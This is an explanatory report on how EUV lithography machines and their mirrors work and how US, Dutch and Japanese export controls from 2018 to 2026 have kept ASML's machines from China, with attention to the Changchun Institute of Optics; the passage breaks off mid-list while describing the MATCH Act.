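# US and Dutch export controls on EUV lithography and the Changchun Institute of Optics

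## What an EUV machine does, and why its mirrors matter

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the patterns of computer chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced processors and memory chips, including the ones that run AI systems. Only ASML, of Veldhoven in the Netherlands, sells the machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that ASML has never sold one to a customer in China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it. Dutch, American and Japanese rules now also cover many older machines, spare parts and repair work.

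China is trying to build its own EUV machine. A state laboratory, the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP), is doing much of the work on the optics. Whether export controls can hold back this effort depends a good deal on which parts of the machine are hard to make, and the mirrors are among the hardest.

### From tin droplet to wafer

Chip lithography works like a slide projector that shrinks the picture instead of enlarging it. Light carries the image of a master pattern, called the mask, onto a silicon disc, called the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating. Chemical processing then turns the image into a physical layer. According to the German optics company Zeiss, the chipmaker repeats this up to a hundred times with different masks until the layers form working transistors and wiring.

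The first difficulty in an EUV machine is making the light. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each about a fortieth of a millimetre across, through a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. A much stronger pulse then vaporises it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, and the plasma emits EUV light. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives the rate as 50,000 droplets a second, while Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age* gives it as 60,000 and puts the plasma's temperature at around 220,000°C.

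A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers this light and focuses it towards the rest of the machine. Small tin explosions go off continuously beside it, so a stream of gas flows over the mirror, turns stray tin into gaseous compounds and carries them away. Today's collectors typically last well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

The light next reaches the illuminator, a group of mirrors that spreads it evenly over the mask and sets the angles at which it arrives. The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern laid over it in a material that absorbs EUV light. The reflected light then goes to the projection optics, six more mirrors that shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer, one field of 26 by 33 mm at a time. Each field holds about five trillion spots of 13 by 13 nm, according to a conference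 talk by Sascha Migura of Zeiss, *Optics for EUV Lithography* (2019).

Older machines use lenses, but air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light's whole path in an EUV machine runs through a vacuum and contains no lenses.

### How fine a pattern the light can print

A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the smallest feature that an optical system can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

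The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 stands for everything else in the process, such as the illumination, the mask design and the coating on the wafer. ASML gives 0.25 as its physical limit, and 0.3 is a demanding but realistic value. With k1 at 0.3, the older technology and the newer one compare as follows:

- Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 43 nm
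- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

Immersion DUV, the previous generation, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the aperture above 1. EUV mirrors work in a vacuum, without water to raise their aperture. Moving to EUV therefore makes the wavelength fourteen times shorter but the aperture four times smaller, so resolution improves by a factor of about three and a half. ASML's own figures are close to the calculation, at 38 nm for immersion DUV and 13 nm for the standard EUV models in its *EUV lithography systems*. Its latest EUV models have an aperture of 0.55, for which the same calculation gives 7.4 nm.

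A single DUV exposure cannot reach EUV dimensions, however refined the process, because the formula gives about 36 nm even at the limit of k1 = 0.25. But a chipmaker can expose the same layer more than once, printing every second line first and then the lines between them. Two exposures of 43 nm lines can in principle produce a pattern about twice as dense, and more exposures make it denser still.

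Each pass, though, needs its own mask and processing steps, adds time on expensive machines, and has to line up with the earlier passes to within a few nanometres or the chip fails. In its *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, ASML promotes EUV to chipmakers as a way to print each layer in one exposure, with fewer masks and steps and a better yield (the share of chips that work). A country without EUV machines can therefore still make chips finer than the 43 nm figure suggests, but it makes them more slowly and throws more of them away. Because immersion DUV machines make this possible, the controls later spread to them too.

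### Where the light goes

An ordinary polished surface reflects almost no EUV light that strikes it head-on. The mirrors work because of their coating, a stack of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers. Each boundary between layers reflects only a little. If each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, however, all these weak reflections leave the mirror in step and add up to a strong one. Soufli, Bajt and colleagues (2008), in *Optics and Multilayer Coatings for EUVL Systems*, describe an ideal stack of 40 pairs, each 7 nm thick, for a total of about 280 nm. The thickness has to be right everywhere on the mirror. Migura gives a tolerance of 0.2%, which on a 7 nm pair comes to 0.014 nm, far less than the width of an atom. (A layer can meet such a figure only as an average over many atoms.)

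Even a very good coating absorbs about 30% of the light, and the losses multiply. A standard machine has four mirrors in the illuminator and six in the projection optics. If each reflects 70%, the share that survives ten reflections is

0.70¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

and if each reflects 65%, it is

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%

Lowering the reflectivity of each of the ten mirrors by five percentage points cuts the light that gets through by more than half. The mask adds an eleventh reflection, which leaves about 2% of the light with the more reflective mirrors.

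This matters because less light makes the machine slower. The coating on the wafer needs a fixed dose, so half the light takes twice as long to deliver it. *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), ASML's own history of the project, recounts that the company spent years raising its source to 250 watts, the power at which a machine could process 125 wafers an hour. If each mirror had reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, the same machine would have needed a source of about 525 watts to keep up that pace. A manufacturer with slightly worse mirror coatings therefore has to compensate with a more powerful light source, the other part that ASML nearly failed to get working.

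### What the mirrors must not do to the light

A mirror must preserve the image as well as reflect enough light. Perfect optics would send light towards each point of the image as a smooth, regular wave, but with real optics some parts of the wave lag and others run ahead. Wavefront error is the root-mean-square size of these departures from the ideal shape across the beam, in nanometres.

Under a common rule in optics, a system is near-perfect if its wavefront error is below one fourteenth of the wavelength. At that threshold, the centre of a focused spot is about 80% as bright as it would be with flawless optics. The threshold is nearly 14 nm for 193 nm light but only 0.96 nm for EUV light, roughly the width of four silicon atoms.

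Production lithography needs a wavefront error much smaller than a fourteenth of the wavelength. A telescope is still good if a star looks slightly dim, but a chipmaker has to print billions of lines at the right width and in the right place, across the whole field, on every wafer. Research optics passed the fourteenth-of-a-wavelength mark long before anybody could mass-produce chips with EUV. Goldberg, Naulleau and colleagues (2004), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, measured a wavefront error of 0.55 nm in a two-mirror test system, which is less than one twenty-fourth of the wavelength. That system printed a field of only 0.6 by 0.2 millimetres, and the first commercial products came fifteen years later.

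Migura's slides show how much further the mirrors had to go. They give surface error, the departure of the polished mirror itself from its intended shape, in picometres (thousandths of a nanometre):

| Zeiss optics for | Surface error of the mirrors |
|---|---|
| Early small-field test tool | 350 pm |
| ASML's first full-field prototypes | 250 pm |
| Pre-production machines | 140 pm |
| Production machines | under 50 pm |

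Surface error and wavefront error are different quantities that are easy to confuse when comparing results from different laboratories. A bump on a mirror shortens the light's path by roughly twice the bump's height, because the light travels less far both to and from the mirror. If six mirrors each have an independent surface error of 50 pm, together they produce a wavefront error of about 0.24 nm (0.1 nm times the square root of six). That is a quarter of the near-perfect threshold, before counting any fault in the coatings or the alignment. Finer roughness also scatters light into parts of the image that should stay dark, or out of the image altogether.

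To reach such surfaces, Zeiss polishes a mirror under computer control, measures it with an interferometer (an instrument that compares light waves to detect tiny differences in height), trims the remaining high spots with an ion beam, and measures again, over many rounds. One mirror takes months. Measuring is as hard as polishing, because nobody can correct an error the instruments do not detect. Soufli and colleagues point out that the steeply curved surfaces suited to large apertures are also the hardest to measure with interferometers. A rival to Zeiss therefore has to develop the measuring equipment along with the mirrors.

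### Who makes what, and how long it took

ASML designs the machine, develops its light source, and assembles and tests the finished product. Carl Zeiss SMT, the chip-equipment arm of Zeiss, makes the collectors, illuminators and projection optics. The illuminator and projection optics contain more than 35,000 parts and weigh 3.5 tonnes. ASML tells investors that Zeiss is its only supplier of optics, and that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business. Another German firm, TRUMPF, supplies the laser. Some critical modules come from the United States, including the generator that makes the tin droplets, and ASML bought the American light-source company Cymer in 2013 to get the source finished. Canon and Nikon of Japan compete with ASML in DUV machines but sell no EUV machines.

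ASML's timeline is a natural yardstick for anyone else's attempt to build an EUV machine. By Hofman's account, ASML assigned a small team to start building a prototype in 2001. The usual version of the dates is a little misleading, because it has the first working prototype built that year (Reuters). ASML shipped the first two prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006 (ASML 2006), and a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, eighteen years after the decision to build a prototype and thirteen years after the first prototypes shipped. ASML puts its spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion over 17 years.

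For most of that time, the light source held ASML up more than the optics did. Migura recalls that an industry survey still listed the optics as a potential showstopper for EUV in 1997, but that by 2001 the same survey expected a solution. Zeiss, ASML's partner since the 1980s, delivered one, so ASML could leave the mirrors to Zeiss. A Chinese project has no such partner and faces the mirrors and the light source together.

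### The Changchun institute

China's nearest equivalent is CIOMP, in the north-eastern city of Changchun. It belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. A group of scientists under the optical physicist Wang Daheng founded it in 1952 as an institute for scientific instruments, and it took its present name in 1999, when it merged with a local physics institute. For most of its history it has worked on precision optics for the state, and much of that work was military. Under Wang it developed optics for missile guidance and contributed to China's submarine-launched ballistic missile. It also trains students up to doctoral level and has spun off companies. The best known, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, runs the Jilin-1 constellation of imaging satellites. The US sanctioned the company in 2023 for supplying imagery to the Russian mercenary force Wagner.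 CIOMP thus came to EUV with decades of experience in difficult optics and the kind of military record that export-control officials look for. Reuters credits it with a central part in China's prototype machine.

### What an export licence is

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular controlled item to a particular buyer abroad. Governments keep lists of goods that need one, mostly weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The exporter applies, stating what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Licences expire, and a government can stop a sale without announcing a ban by declining to issue a new one.

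The country that goods leave normally decides whether to allow the export, for practical reasons as much as legal ones. The exporter is subject to that country's courts, and the country's customs officers can stop the shipment. In the European Union, member states issue most licences, so ASML applies to the Dutch government when it wants to ship a machine from Veldhoven to China. The United States lobbies the Dutch government against sales it opposes. It also claims authority over the machines on the ground that American parts or technology went into them. ASML reports that it needs licences for EUV systems and certain immersion DUV systems under "Dutch, US and other applicable laws".

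## How the Netherlands came to withhold the EUV licence

In 2018 the Dutch government issued ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to China. The licence expired unused the following summer, and the government has not issued another. Most of what is publicly known about the months between the licence's issue and expiry comes from a Reuters investigation, *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 6 January 2020).

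### The order and the licence

ASML has never named the customer. The Nikkei Asian Review and others identified it as SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's biggest contract chipmaker, which did not comment. The order probably dates from the first months of 2018, since *The Chip Choke Point* (De Chant, 2021) describes it as more than a year and a half old by early November 2019. Reports put the machine's price at $120 million to $150 million.

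ASML needed a licence because EUV machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 states on which dual-use goods should need an export licence. The list's electronics category covers lithography equipment and explicitly mentions EUV, according to *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020), a report on the trade site Optics.org. Listed goods can still be exported with a licence. The EU copies changes to the list into its Dual-Use Regulation, and the Dutch government then decides case by case, before the goods leave, whether to grant a licence, as the trade minister Sigrid Kaag told parliament in 2020.

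*ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020) reports a simpler explanation from Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who told reporters that ASML can sell to any Wassenaar country but needs a special licence for China because China is not one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan is not a member either, and its chipmaker TSMC is one of ASML's main EUV customers. Because of the listing, the Dutch government had to decide whether to allow the sale to China, and in 2018 it decided to allow it.

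### Why Washington could not block the sale itself

US officials first looked for a way to stop the machine under American law. The obvious tool was the de minimis rule, which puts a foreign-made product under US export control if enough of its value comes from controlled American parts. Kaag (2020), in *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma*, explained the test to Dutch MPs. For most destinations the threshold was 25%:

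value of controlled US parts / value of the finished product

Only parts that are themselves under US export control count towards the threshold. A $150 million machine would have had to contain about $37.5 million worth of them before the United States could require its own licence. A product over the threshold needs two licences, one Dutch and one American, and Kaag thought it likely that some Dutch companies had already had to apply for both. Neither the Netherlands nor any other EU country had a similar rule for European parts in American products.

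The US Commerce Department audited ASML's machine, two people told Reuters, and one of them said that it came in under 25%. That is a single unnamed source for the fact on which the whole story turns. Still, what the US government did next fits. It would have had little reason to spend months lobbying an ally if it could have refused the licence itself, and by November 2019 the department was considering a lower threshold. (It later lowered the threshold for some chipmaking equipment.)

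Blacklisting SMIC would not have stopped the EUV sale, because the American blacklist only restricts goods already under US control. Washington had one blunter option. Charles Kupperman, deputy national security adviser in 2019, later recalled telling Dutch diplomats that ASML's machines would not work without American components, and that the White House could restrict exports of those components to the Netherlands. This was more useful as a threat, because imposing the restriction would also have put ASML's deliveries to Intel, Samsung and TSMC at risk.

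### The campaign of 2018 and 2019

One former senior official told De Chant that the lobbying began almost as soon as SMIC placed its order. Alper and colleagues date it to after the Dutch issued the licence, also in 2018. Over the following months, American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks. US Defense Department officials explained the security risks to their Dutch counterparts several times, and there were meetings at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. According to De Chant, the US also asked Japan for assurances that it would not sell next-generation lithography machines to Chinese companies. Japan had no EUV machines to sell, but ASML's only serious competitors were Japanese.

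Secretary of State Mike Pompeo came to The Hague in early June 2019 for a summit on entrepreneurship. On 3 June he publicly asked allies not to endanger shared security interests, without mentioning chip equipment. Three of Reuters' sources said he privately urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale.

ASML had not delivered the machine when its licence expired on 30 June, and it applied for a new one. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House. Kupperman raised the sale with the Dutch delegation, and Rutte received a classified intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. Alper and colleagues report that the Dutch government decided shortly afterwards not to renew the licence. The ministry would normally have considered a renewal within eight weeks, by 25 August, but its public database showed no new licence for that period.

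The White House visit therefore came 18 days after the licence expired and could only have affected the renewal. Some accounts, including *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China*, wrongly put the visit in July 2018, which would place the intelligence report near the start of the campaign instead of at its end. The error probably comes from the Reuters article, which gives the date as "July 18" with no year, shortly after a passage about 2018. But the article also places the visit six weeks after Pompeo's trip to The Hague, which was in 2019.

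### How much of this is on the record

The Dutch licence database shows that ASML's old licence expired and was not renewed, and Wennink confirmed in January 2020 that the company had applied again after the expiry. Pete Hoekstra, the US ambassador in The Hague, confirmed the American pressure. He told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that the US had made its view "very clear to the Dutch", and called EUV a sensitive technology that "does not belong in certain places" (DutchNews.nl, *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China*, 2020).

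The details are less certain. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the number of rounds of talks and for what Pompeo said to Rutte, and on one former US official for its account of the intelligence report. It could not establish whether President Trump himself raised the sale with Rutte.

Dutch ministers have never explained their reasoning. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the government has sovereign discretion over such licences and, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020), that it weighs economic and security interests. James Andrew Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told De Chant that the Dutch would have approved the licence if left alone. The best evidence for his view is that they had already approved one for the same machine. But the Dutch were also reviewing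 their China policy. In spring 2019 ministries, security services and employers worked on a new China strategy and reached what Knoop, in Het Financieele Dagblad, called a rather watery compromise between security and trade. American pressure was probably decisive, but the Dutch government was already having doubts.

### What China, the Dutch parliament and ASML made of it

China's ambassador, Xu Hong, replied in the same newspaper in mid-January 2020. He said the Netherlands was "politicising our trade relationship under American pressure", and that relations would suffer if this continued. The US and China signed a preliminary trade deal that same week, which, as eeNews Analog's *China warns Netherlands over blocked ASML export* notes, raised some hope that the dispute would ease, but the dispute continued.

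Dutch MPs disliked pressure from either China or the United States. Kees Verhoeven, of the governing party D66, compared his country to a ping-pong ball between the two, and almost every party insisted that the Netherlands alone decides who gets a Dutch licence. Knoop was sceptical, and pointed out that The Hague found such firm statements hard to turn into action.

Wennink said he was surprised to have waited so long for an answer, but that the delay would have "zero impact" on ASML's finances because machines that could not go to one country would go to another. The figures support this in the short term. In 2019 ASML sold 26 EUV machines for €2.8 billion and took EUV orders worth €6.2 billion, and it could not build machines fast enough for its existing customers. It had more to lose in the longer term, as Het Financieele Dagblad reported that the company was counting on billions of euros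 of EUV sales in China.

### An application without an answer

The Dutch government did not announce a refusal, which spared it from explicitly saying no to Beijing. In February 2021, more than a year and a half after the licence expired, ASML told De Chant that the government was still processing its request. Later that year, Wennink told investors that the matter was with the Dutch government and ASML would have to wait, according to Hetzner (2021) in *‘Gone too far’*. In November 2022, the Taipei Times (2022) reported only that ASML had been unable to get approval.

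The United States campaigned against the sale in 2019, but the legal obstacle was a missing Dutch licence. Fortune (2024) is therefore mistaken in writing that "U.S. rules imposed in 2019" had stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China, as are other outlets that use similar shorthand. If the reported audit was right, a Dutch government could have issued the licence at any time in the next few years without ASML breaking the de minimis rule.

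This is why the American effort had to continue after it succeeded. The Biden administration took it over from Trump's. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended working directly with the Dutch and Japanese to deny China licences for both EUV and immersion DUV machines. It wanted to keep China two generations behind in chipmaking. The commission considered the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose decisions are not binding, too slow.

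### Has the ban held?

In June 2026 the US government raised the possibility that an EUV machine had reached China. Bloomberg reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had met senior ASML executives several times and told them that Washington believed a machine could be operating there (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

Senior officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, they said they had information that the company had exported equipment associated with EUV machines, including special transport systems. They declined to show any of this information because they considered it too sensitive. The Commerce Department did not reply when Bloomberg asked whether it had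 proof that a machine was in China. The officials also claimed to know much less than Lutnick feared, since transport equipment cannot print a chip. Gore-Langton adds that the US had aired such suspicions before without producing evidence.

Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that ASML told Reuters it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any parts or other equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". The literal wording might not cover a transport system, which is not used inside the machine, but Gore-Langton reports that ASML also denies exporting EUV-related equipment.

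The company also circulated a count. Of the 340 EUV machines it has built, 314 are running and 26 are retired, and it says that none are in China. ASML's case rests on several practical points:

- A machine weighs about 180 tonnes, has some 100,000 components and travels on several aircraft.
- Customers cannot take one apart, move it and reinstall it without ASML's help.
- Working machines communicate continuously with ASML, which would notice an interruption.

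This is convincing for a complete, working machine, and *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea of a smuggled one. The live connection is weaker evidence for the 26 retired machines, where ASML presumably has to rely on its records. It is harder still to rule out that parts reached China. Some experts think components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, and ASML's statement covers only what ASML itself shipped. People briefed on the American allegation described it to the magazine as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Others suspected that the real complaint was about ASML's exports of older DUV equipment, most of which the controls did not cover. An EUV machine running in China would also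 not have to be ASML's, since Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own prototype in Shenzhen.

An internal foreign ministry note of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), called the content of the Bloomberg article "geruchten", or rumours. A week later the trade minister answered written questions from parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026). He wrote that there was no cause for enforcement at that moment, and would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence. When asked whether he agreed that neither unproven allegations nor foreign pressure should steer Dutch export controls, he answered only yes. His answer on foreign pressure is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2019.

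ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 on 2 December.

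## The US rules of 2022 to 2024 and how the Dutch and Japanese aligned

In 2019 the United States had no legal power of its own to stop ASML's sale, so it had to persuade the Dutch government to stop it. The United States gave itself such powers in three packages of rules between October 2022 and December 2024. It did not apply many of them to the Netherlands and Japan, on the understanding that both would control much the same equipment themselves. The Dutch government still decides on most of what ASML ships from Veldhoven, but the United States could now apply its own rules if Dutch controls fell short.

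### October 2022: factories, toolmakers and American staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, released the first package of rules on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) is best known for restricting the sale of AI chips to China, but its other half was meant to keep China from making such chips itself.

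The package added a group of chipmaking machines to the American control list, all for depositing thin layers of material on a wafer. It added no lithography machines, though EUV machines were already on the list. Immersion DUV machines stayed off it for another year.

A broader restriction depended on what the buyer would do with the goods. Sellers needed a licence for any item under US control, however ordinary, if they knew it would help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that made any of the following:

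- processors and other logic chips at the 16/14 nm generation or finer, or with transistors that stand up from the surface of the chip
- flash memory with 128 or more layers
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly the cells are packed, of 18 nm or less

BIS would normally refuse these licences, but it would judge applications case by case for factories in China that belong to American or allied companies. A seller of chipmaking equipment or materials who did not know how advanced the factory was also needed a licence.

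Another clause in the same rule mattered more for an institute like CIOMP, because it required a licence for any US-controlled item that the seller knew would be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, including parts for lithography machines. An American firm selling a vacuum pump for a Chinese EUV prototype would have needed a licence even if the pump was not on any control list. A year later BIS narrowed the clause to items on its control list and to buyers headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The agency explained that if China could build its own tools, the controls on chip factories would become obsolete. The clause still covered only goods under US control, so it did not stop the same buyer from getting a German or Japanese pump with little American content.

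The last part of the package restricted "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories, even if the equipment was outside US control. Most of ASML's machines were outside US control, as long as their controlled American content was below the ordinary 25% threshold. Dutch engineers at ASML could still repair these machines at advanced Chinese factories, but their American colleagues no longer could without a licence. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The restriction on these employees lasted about thirteen months, until BIS exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in allied countries.

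### The understanding of early 2023

Most of these rules hurt American toolmakers more than their foreign competitors. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises the 43 responses BIS received to the package. Many companies warned that controls by one country alone would not work, because foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts and sell to China anyway. One pointed out that no ally had placed similar limits on what its citizens could do for Chinese chip factories.

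Governments normally agree on common export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so agreement on controls aimed at China was unlikely. BIS said that it was only acting ahead of an eventual Wassenaar decision, and that the matter was too urgent to wait.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands negotiated among themselves instead, and reached an understanding in Washington at the end of January 2023. They published no text, so the clearest evidence of the terms is what Japan and the Netherlands did next.

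Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023. They added 23 kinds of equipment to the Japanese control list: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for annealing (heat treatment) and inspection. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September. They covered some deposition equipment and, most importantly for ASML, its more precise immersion DUV machines, from the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i upwards. Both countries required a licence to export the listed goods, without naming China. Japan made licences easier to get for some forty friendly destinations.

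The Netherlands and Japan controlled exports of listed goods but, unlike the United States, did not limit servicing by their own citizens or impose a general ban on supplying advanced factories. Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell unlisted parts to factories that American companies could not supply at all.

### October 2023: a threshold of zero

The second American package, which took effect on 17 November 2023, added immersion DUV machines to the US control list. BIS separated the machines that worried it from older ones by overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. Resolution could not distinguish them because all immersion machines have the same wavelength and similar lenses. Overlay was a sensible choice because it limits how well a factory can build up a fine pattern from several exposures.

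BIS divided the machines into two bands:

- overlay of 1.50 nm or better
- overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm

The Dutch rule already covered the more precise band, because it used the same limit of 1.50 nm. ASML could still sell machines in the second band without a Dutch licence, and BIS cut the de minimis threshold for these machines to zero. If a $60 million machine contained $3 million worth of controlled American parts, their share would be 5%, well below the ordinary 25% threshold, and the machine would fall outside US control. Under the zero threshold, any controlled American part brings the machine under US control.

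BIS limited the zero threshold in two ways. It applied only to machines, and parts specially designed for them, that were going to be used for advanced chips, and it did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands could therefore either license the machines itself or leave the licensing to the United States.

In the same package, BIS listed several items needed to use EUV, including equipment for inspecting EUV masks, applying the light-sensitive coatings EUV requires, and making pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask. It also listed machines that deposit the multilayer reflector on an EUV mask. This coating closely resembles the one on the projection mirrors, so the control relates to technology CIOMP needs, although it covers only equipment designed for masks.

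### Two Dutch decisions in 2024

On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had partly withdrawn an export licence for two of its newest immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The licence covered shipments in 2023, so little of it remained to be withdrawn. ASML said the decision affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially affect its results for the year. Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked for the shipments to stop. American pressure had also influenced a Dutch licensing decision in 2019.

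ASML also said that the new American rules restricted some "mid critical" immersion machines at a limited number of advanced factories. These were the machines in BIS's second band. ASML therefore had to apply to Washington before shipping certain machines from the Netherlands, and the Dutch government had no say.

The Dutch government ended this arrangement on 7 September 2024, when it extended its own licensing to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. This triggered BIS's exception for countries with their own control, so ASML had to seek licences from The Hague instead of Washington. ASML called the change technical, and it had little effect on the company's finances. It mattered politically because the Dutch government regained the power to decide on exports by the country's largest technology company. The Dutch requirement was also stricter in one respect, since it covered every customer in China,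 while the American one had covered only advanced factories.

### December 2024: how a machine was made

By late 2024, BIS had concluded that Chinese companies were still buying a good deal of equipment made outside the United States with the help of American technology. Its response, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), relied on the foreign direct product rule. The de minimis test counts the American parts in a product, but the foreign direct product rule depends on how the product was made. Under the new versions, foreign chipmaking equipment falls under US control if any of these is true:

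- specified American technology or software was used directly to make it
- it comes from a plant whose main equipment was itself made with such technology
- it contains a component from such a plant

The last condition is extremely broad because a lithography machine contains many computer chips, and nearly every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment. BIS told exporters to presume that any chip had been made with at least one relevant American tool. In practice, a single chip is enough to suggest that a machine may be covered, and the exporter has to resolve the question before shipping it. The condition also makes it harder to avoid the rules by "designing out" American parts, which companies had warned about. A toolmaker can replace an American valve or sensor, but it would struggle to find chips made without American tools.

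BIS wrote two rules on this basis. One covers the most advanced equipment, including EUV machines and the more precise immersion machines, when it is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment, including the less precise immersion machines, but only when a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List is involved. The Entity List is BIS's list of organisations to which exports of US-controlled goods need a licence.

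According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), BIS added 140 organisations to that list in a companion rule and gave the Footnote 5 mark to nine of them and to seven that were already listed. CIOMP joined the list in January 2025. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) explains in the companion rule, a committee of several departments adds an organisation by majority vote but has to be unanimous to remove one.

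The new rules would have let Washington block almost everything ASML sells to advanced factories in China, but BIS exempted exports from a list of countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan. BIS reasoned that these governments belong to the international export control agreements and have the legal authority to control the equipment themselves. South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list, but exporters there can be exempt from the rule for the most advanced equipment if their governments adopt equivalent controls. The exemption does not cover subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

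Unlike in 2019, the United States now has a rule broad enough to cover an EUV machine, but it has chosen not to apply that rule to exports from the Netherlands. If a Dutch government licensed an EUV machine for China, BIS could take the Netherlands off the exempt list.

The package also covered ways to get more out of older machines. BIS controlled products that raise the output of immersion DUV machines, instruments that improve their overlay, and software that helps split a fine pattern across several masks. It also added controls on nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern into the coating on the wafer instead of projecting it with light. Morgan Lewis counted 24 new types of equipment and three types of software in the package.

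New guidance warned service companies about customers who might be hiding something. One warning sign is a request to maintain a machine altered for more advanced work after export. Another is a new customer whose senior engineers also work for a company on the Entity List. If a factory for older chips is physically connected to one for advanced chips, exporters have to treat both as advanced unless they can show otherwise.

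On 1 April 2025, the Dutch government extended its own controls by requiring licences for certain measuring and inspection equipment. ASML makes such equipment as well as lithography machines.

### One machine under successive rules

The NXT:1980i is an example of how the power to license a Dutch machine shifted between governments. ASML specifies its overlay as about 1.6 nm, which is just outside the range covered by the Dutch rule of 2023 but inside the second American band. The table assumes that ASML ships a new machine from the Netherlands to China and that controlled American parts make up less than 25% of its value.

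| Date of shipment | Factory making advanced chips | Factory making older chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | No licence needed for the machine | No licence needed |
| 17 November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | US licence | No licence needed |
| From 7 September 2024 | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |

In the first period, which began in October 2022, ASML needed a US licence to have American staff install or service the machine at an advanced factory. The table has no row for the December 2024 package because the Netherlands is exempt.

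However, the exemption depends on where a machine is shipped from. If ASML shipped a used NXT:1980i from Taiwan to a Footnote 5 company, it would need an American licence, even though ASML is Dutch. So would the owner of a machine already in China who transferred it to a Footnote 5 company there. A Chinese seller has little reason to apply for one, and BIS had already acknowledged in 2023 that transfers within China were a concern. BIS was somewhat reassured that equipment makers usually keep their own staff at customers' factories.

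The newer NXT:2000i has needed a Dutch licence for any customer in China since September 2023, and no rule in the three American packages has replaced that requirement.

### The MATCH Act

The three countries' rules now overlap a great deal but are not the same. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026, would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. If they did not, the United States would extend its own controls to their products. BIS did something similar in 2023 when it offered the Netherlands a choice over the second band of immersion machines, but it set no deadline.

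The bill deals with immersion DUV machines, servicing and components. The existing rules leave a gap in each of these areas:

- **Immersion DUV.** A Dutch licensing requirement is not a ban. The Hague can approve a sale that Washington would refuse.
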